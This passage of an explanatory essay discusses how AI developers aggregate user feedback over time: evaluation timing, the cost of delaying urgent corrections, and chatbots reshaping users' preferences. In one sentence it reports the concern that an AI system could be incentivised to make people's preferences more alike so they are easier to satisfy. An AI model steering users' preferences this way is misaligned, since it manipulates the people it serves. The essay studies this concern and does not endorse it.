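Suppose there are only two friends, one who likes Thai food and one who likes Italian, and they have 20 dinners. If the assistant alternates, the counts are 5 and 5 after ten dinners and 10 and 10 after twenty, so the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If it books eight Thai dinners and two Italian ones, then two Thai and eight Italian, the score is 8 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 1,600. Ten Thai dinners followed by ten Italian ones score zero, because the friend who likes Italian had a count of zero at the first check.

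The scores therefore depend heavily on the timing of the checks. A single check after 20 dinners would give all three plans 100, while a check after every dinner would give them all zero, since somebody always has to wait for the first turn. Klassen and colleagues call the single check long-term evaluation, the check after every dinner anytime evaluation, and the check after every ten dinners periodic evaluation.

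A periodic check on AI feedback would stop a company from endlessly promising that a future model will serve a neglected group. Each new model could, for example, prioritize problems that the last one left unsolved for a different group of users. But someone who needs accurate medical advice today gains nothing from a better model next year, so turn-taking suits preferences better than urgent needs. A chatbot can also often satisfy different people at once. Many people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. The mathematics chatbot could offer a hint first and give a complete solution to anyone who asked.

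The formula counts later users only if the designer lists them and estimates how well each decision serves them. Because the formula uses multiplication, neglecting them completely would then bring the score to zero. This protects them strongly, but it also gives great power to whoever makes the estimates. Klassen and colleagues offer a framework and leave open which version would best combine people's preferences.

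### Delay also has victims

Waiting for better feedback can harm people who need a correction now. If a chatbot tells 500 people a week the wrong dose of a medicine, a four-week delay exposes another 2,000 to the error. They have as much claim to protection as people who will use the model next year.

This objection does not apply to every design. A panel can follow users after release, and a company can keep provenance records without delaying anything. Even a spokesperson who can delay other decisions could be given no power to delay withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI would then not have needed the spokesperson's permission to reverse the GPT-4o update within days.

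An urgent correction may be a bad long-term rule. The company might tell the chatbot to refuse all questions about medicine, which would stop the wrong doses but leave people without useful advice. It could apply such a rule at once and let it lapse after 90 days unless a review supported keeping it. Managers would be tempted to call every change urgent, so they should have to publish how often they use the exception.

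### When the AI has changed what people want

Asking later users is less helpful if the AI has already shaped their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so a developer cannot treat those preferences as a fixed target. Klassen and colleagues add that an AI system could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, because they would then be easier to satisfy.

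Suppose that in March, 70% of the mathematics students say they want to be able to solve problems on their own. By September, this has fallen to 45% among users of the new version and 65% among users of the old one. If the company surveyed only users of the new version, it would find that most students no longer mind depending on the chatbot, and it might keep the rule for that reason. Comparing the two groups shows that the new version probably caused about 20 points of the 25-point drop.

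It does not show that the change was bad. Schools deliberately change what students want, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI should influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that stay within limits on manipulation. Their framework is theoretical, and its test of reflection is hard to apply to someone whose standards the AI has also changed.

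The wording of a question can also influence people. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when they read its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. A company that asked students whether they enjoyed "saving time" would get different answers from one that asked whether they had "stopped practicing".

Exam results help because they do not depend on what students say they want. The company still has to decide that passing the exam matters, and many effects of a chatbot have no comparable measure. The company could also ask students for their goals before they start using the model, then show them their answers six months later and ask whether they still agree. A student who has since decided to study history may have good reasons for no longer caring about equations, and should be free to say so.
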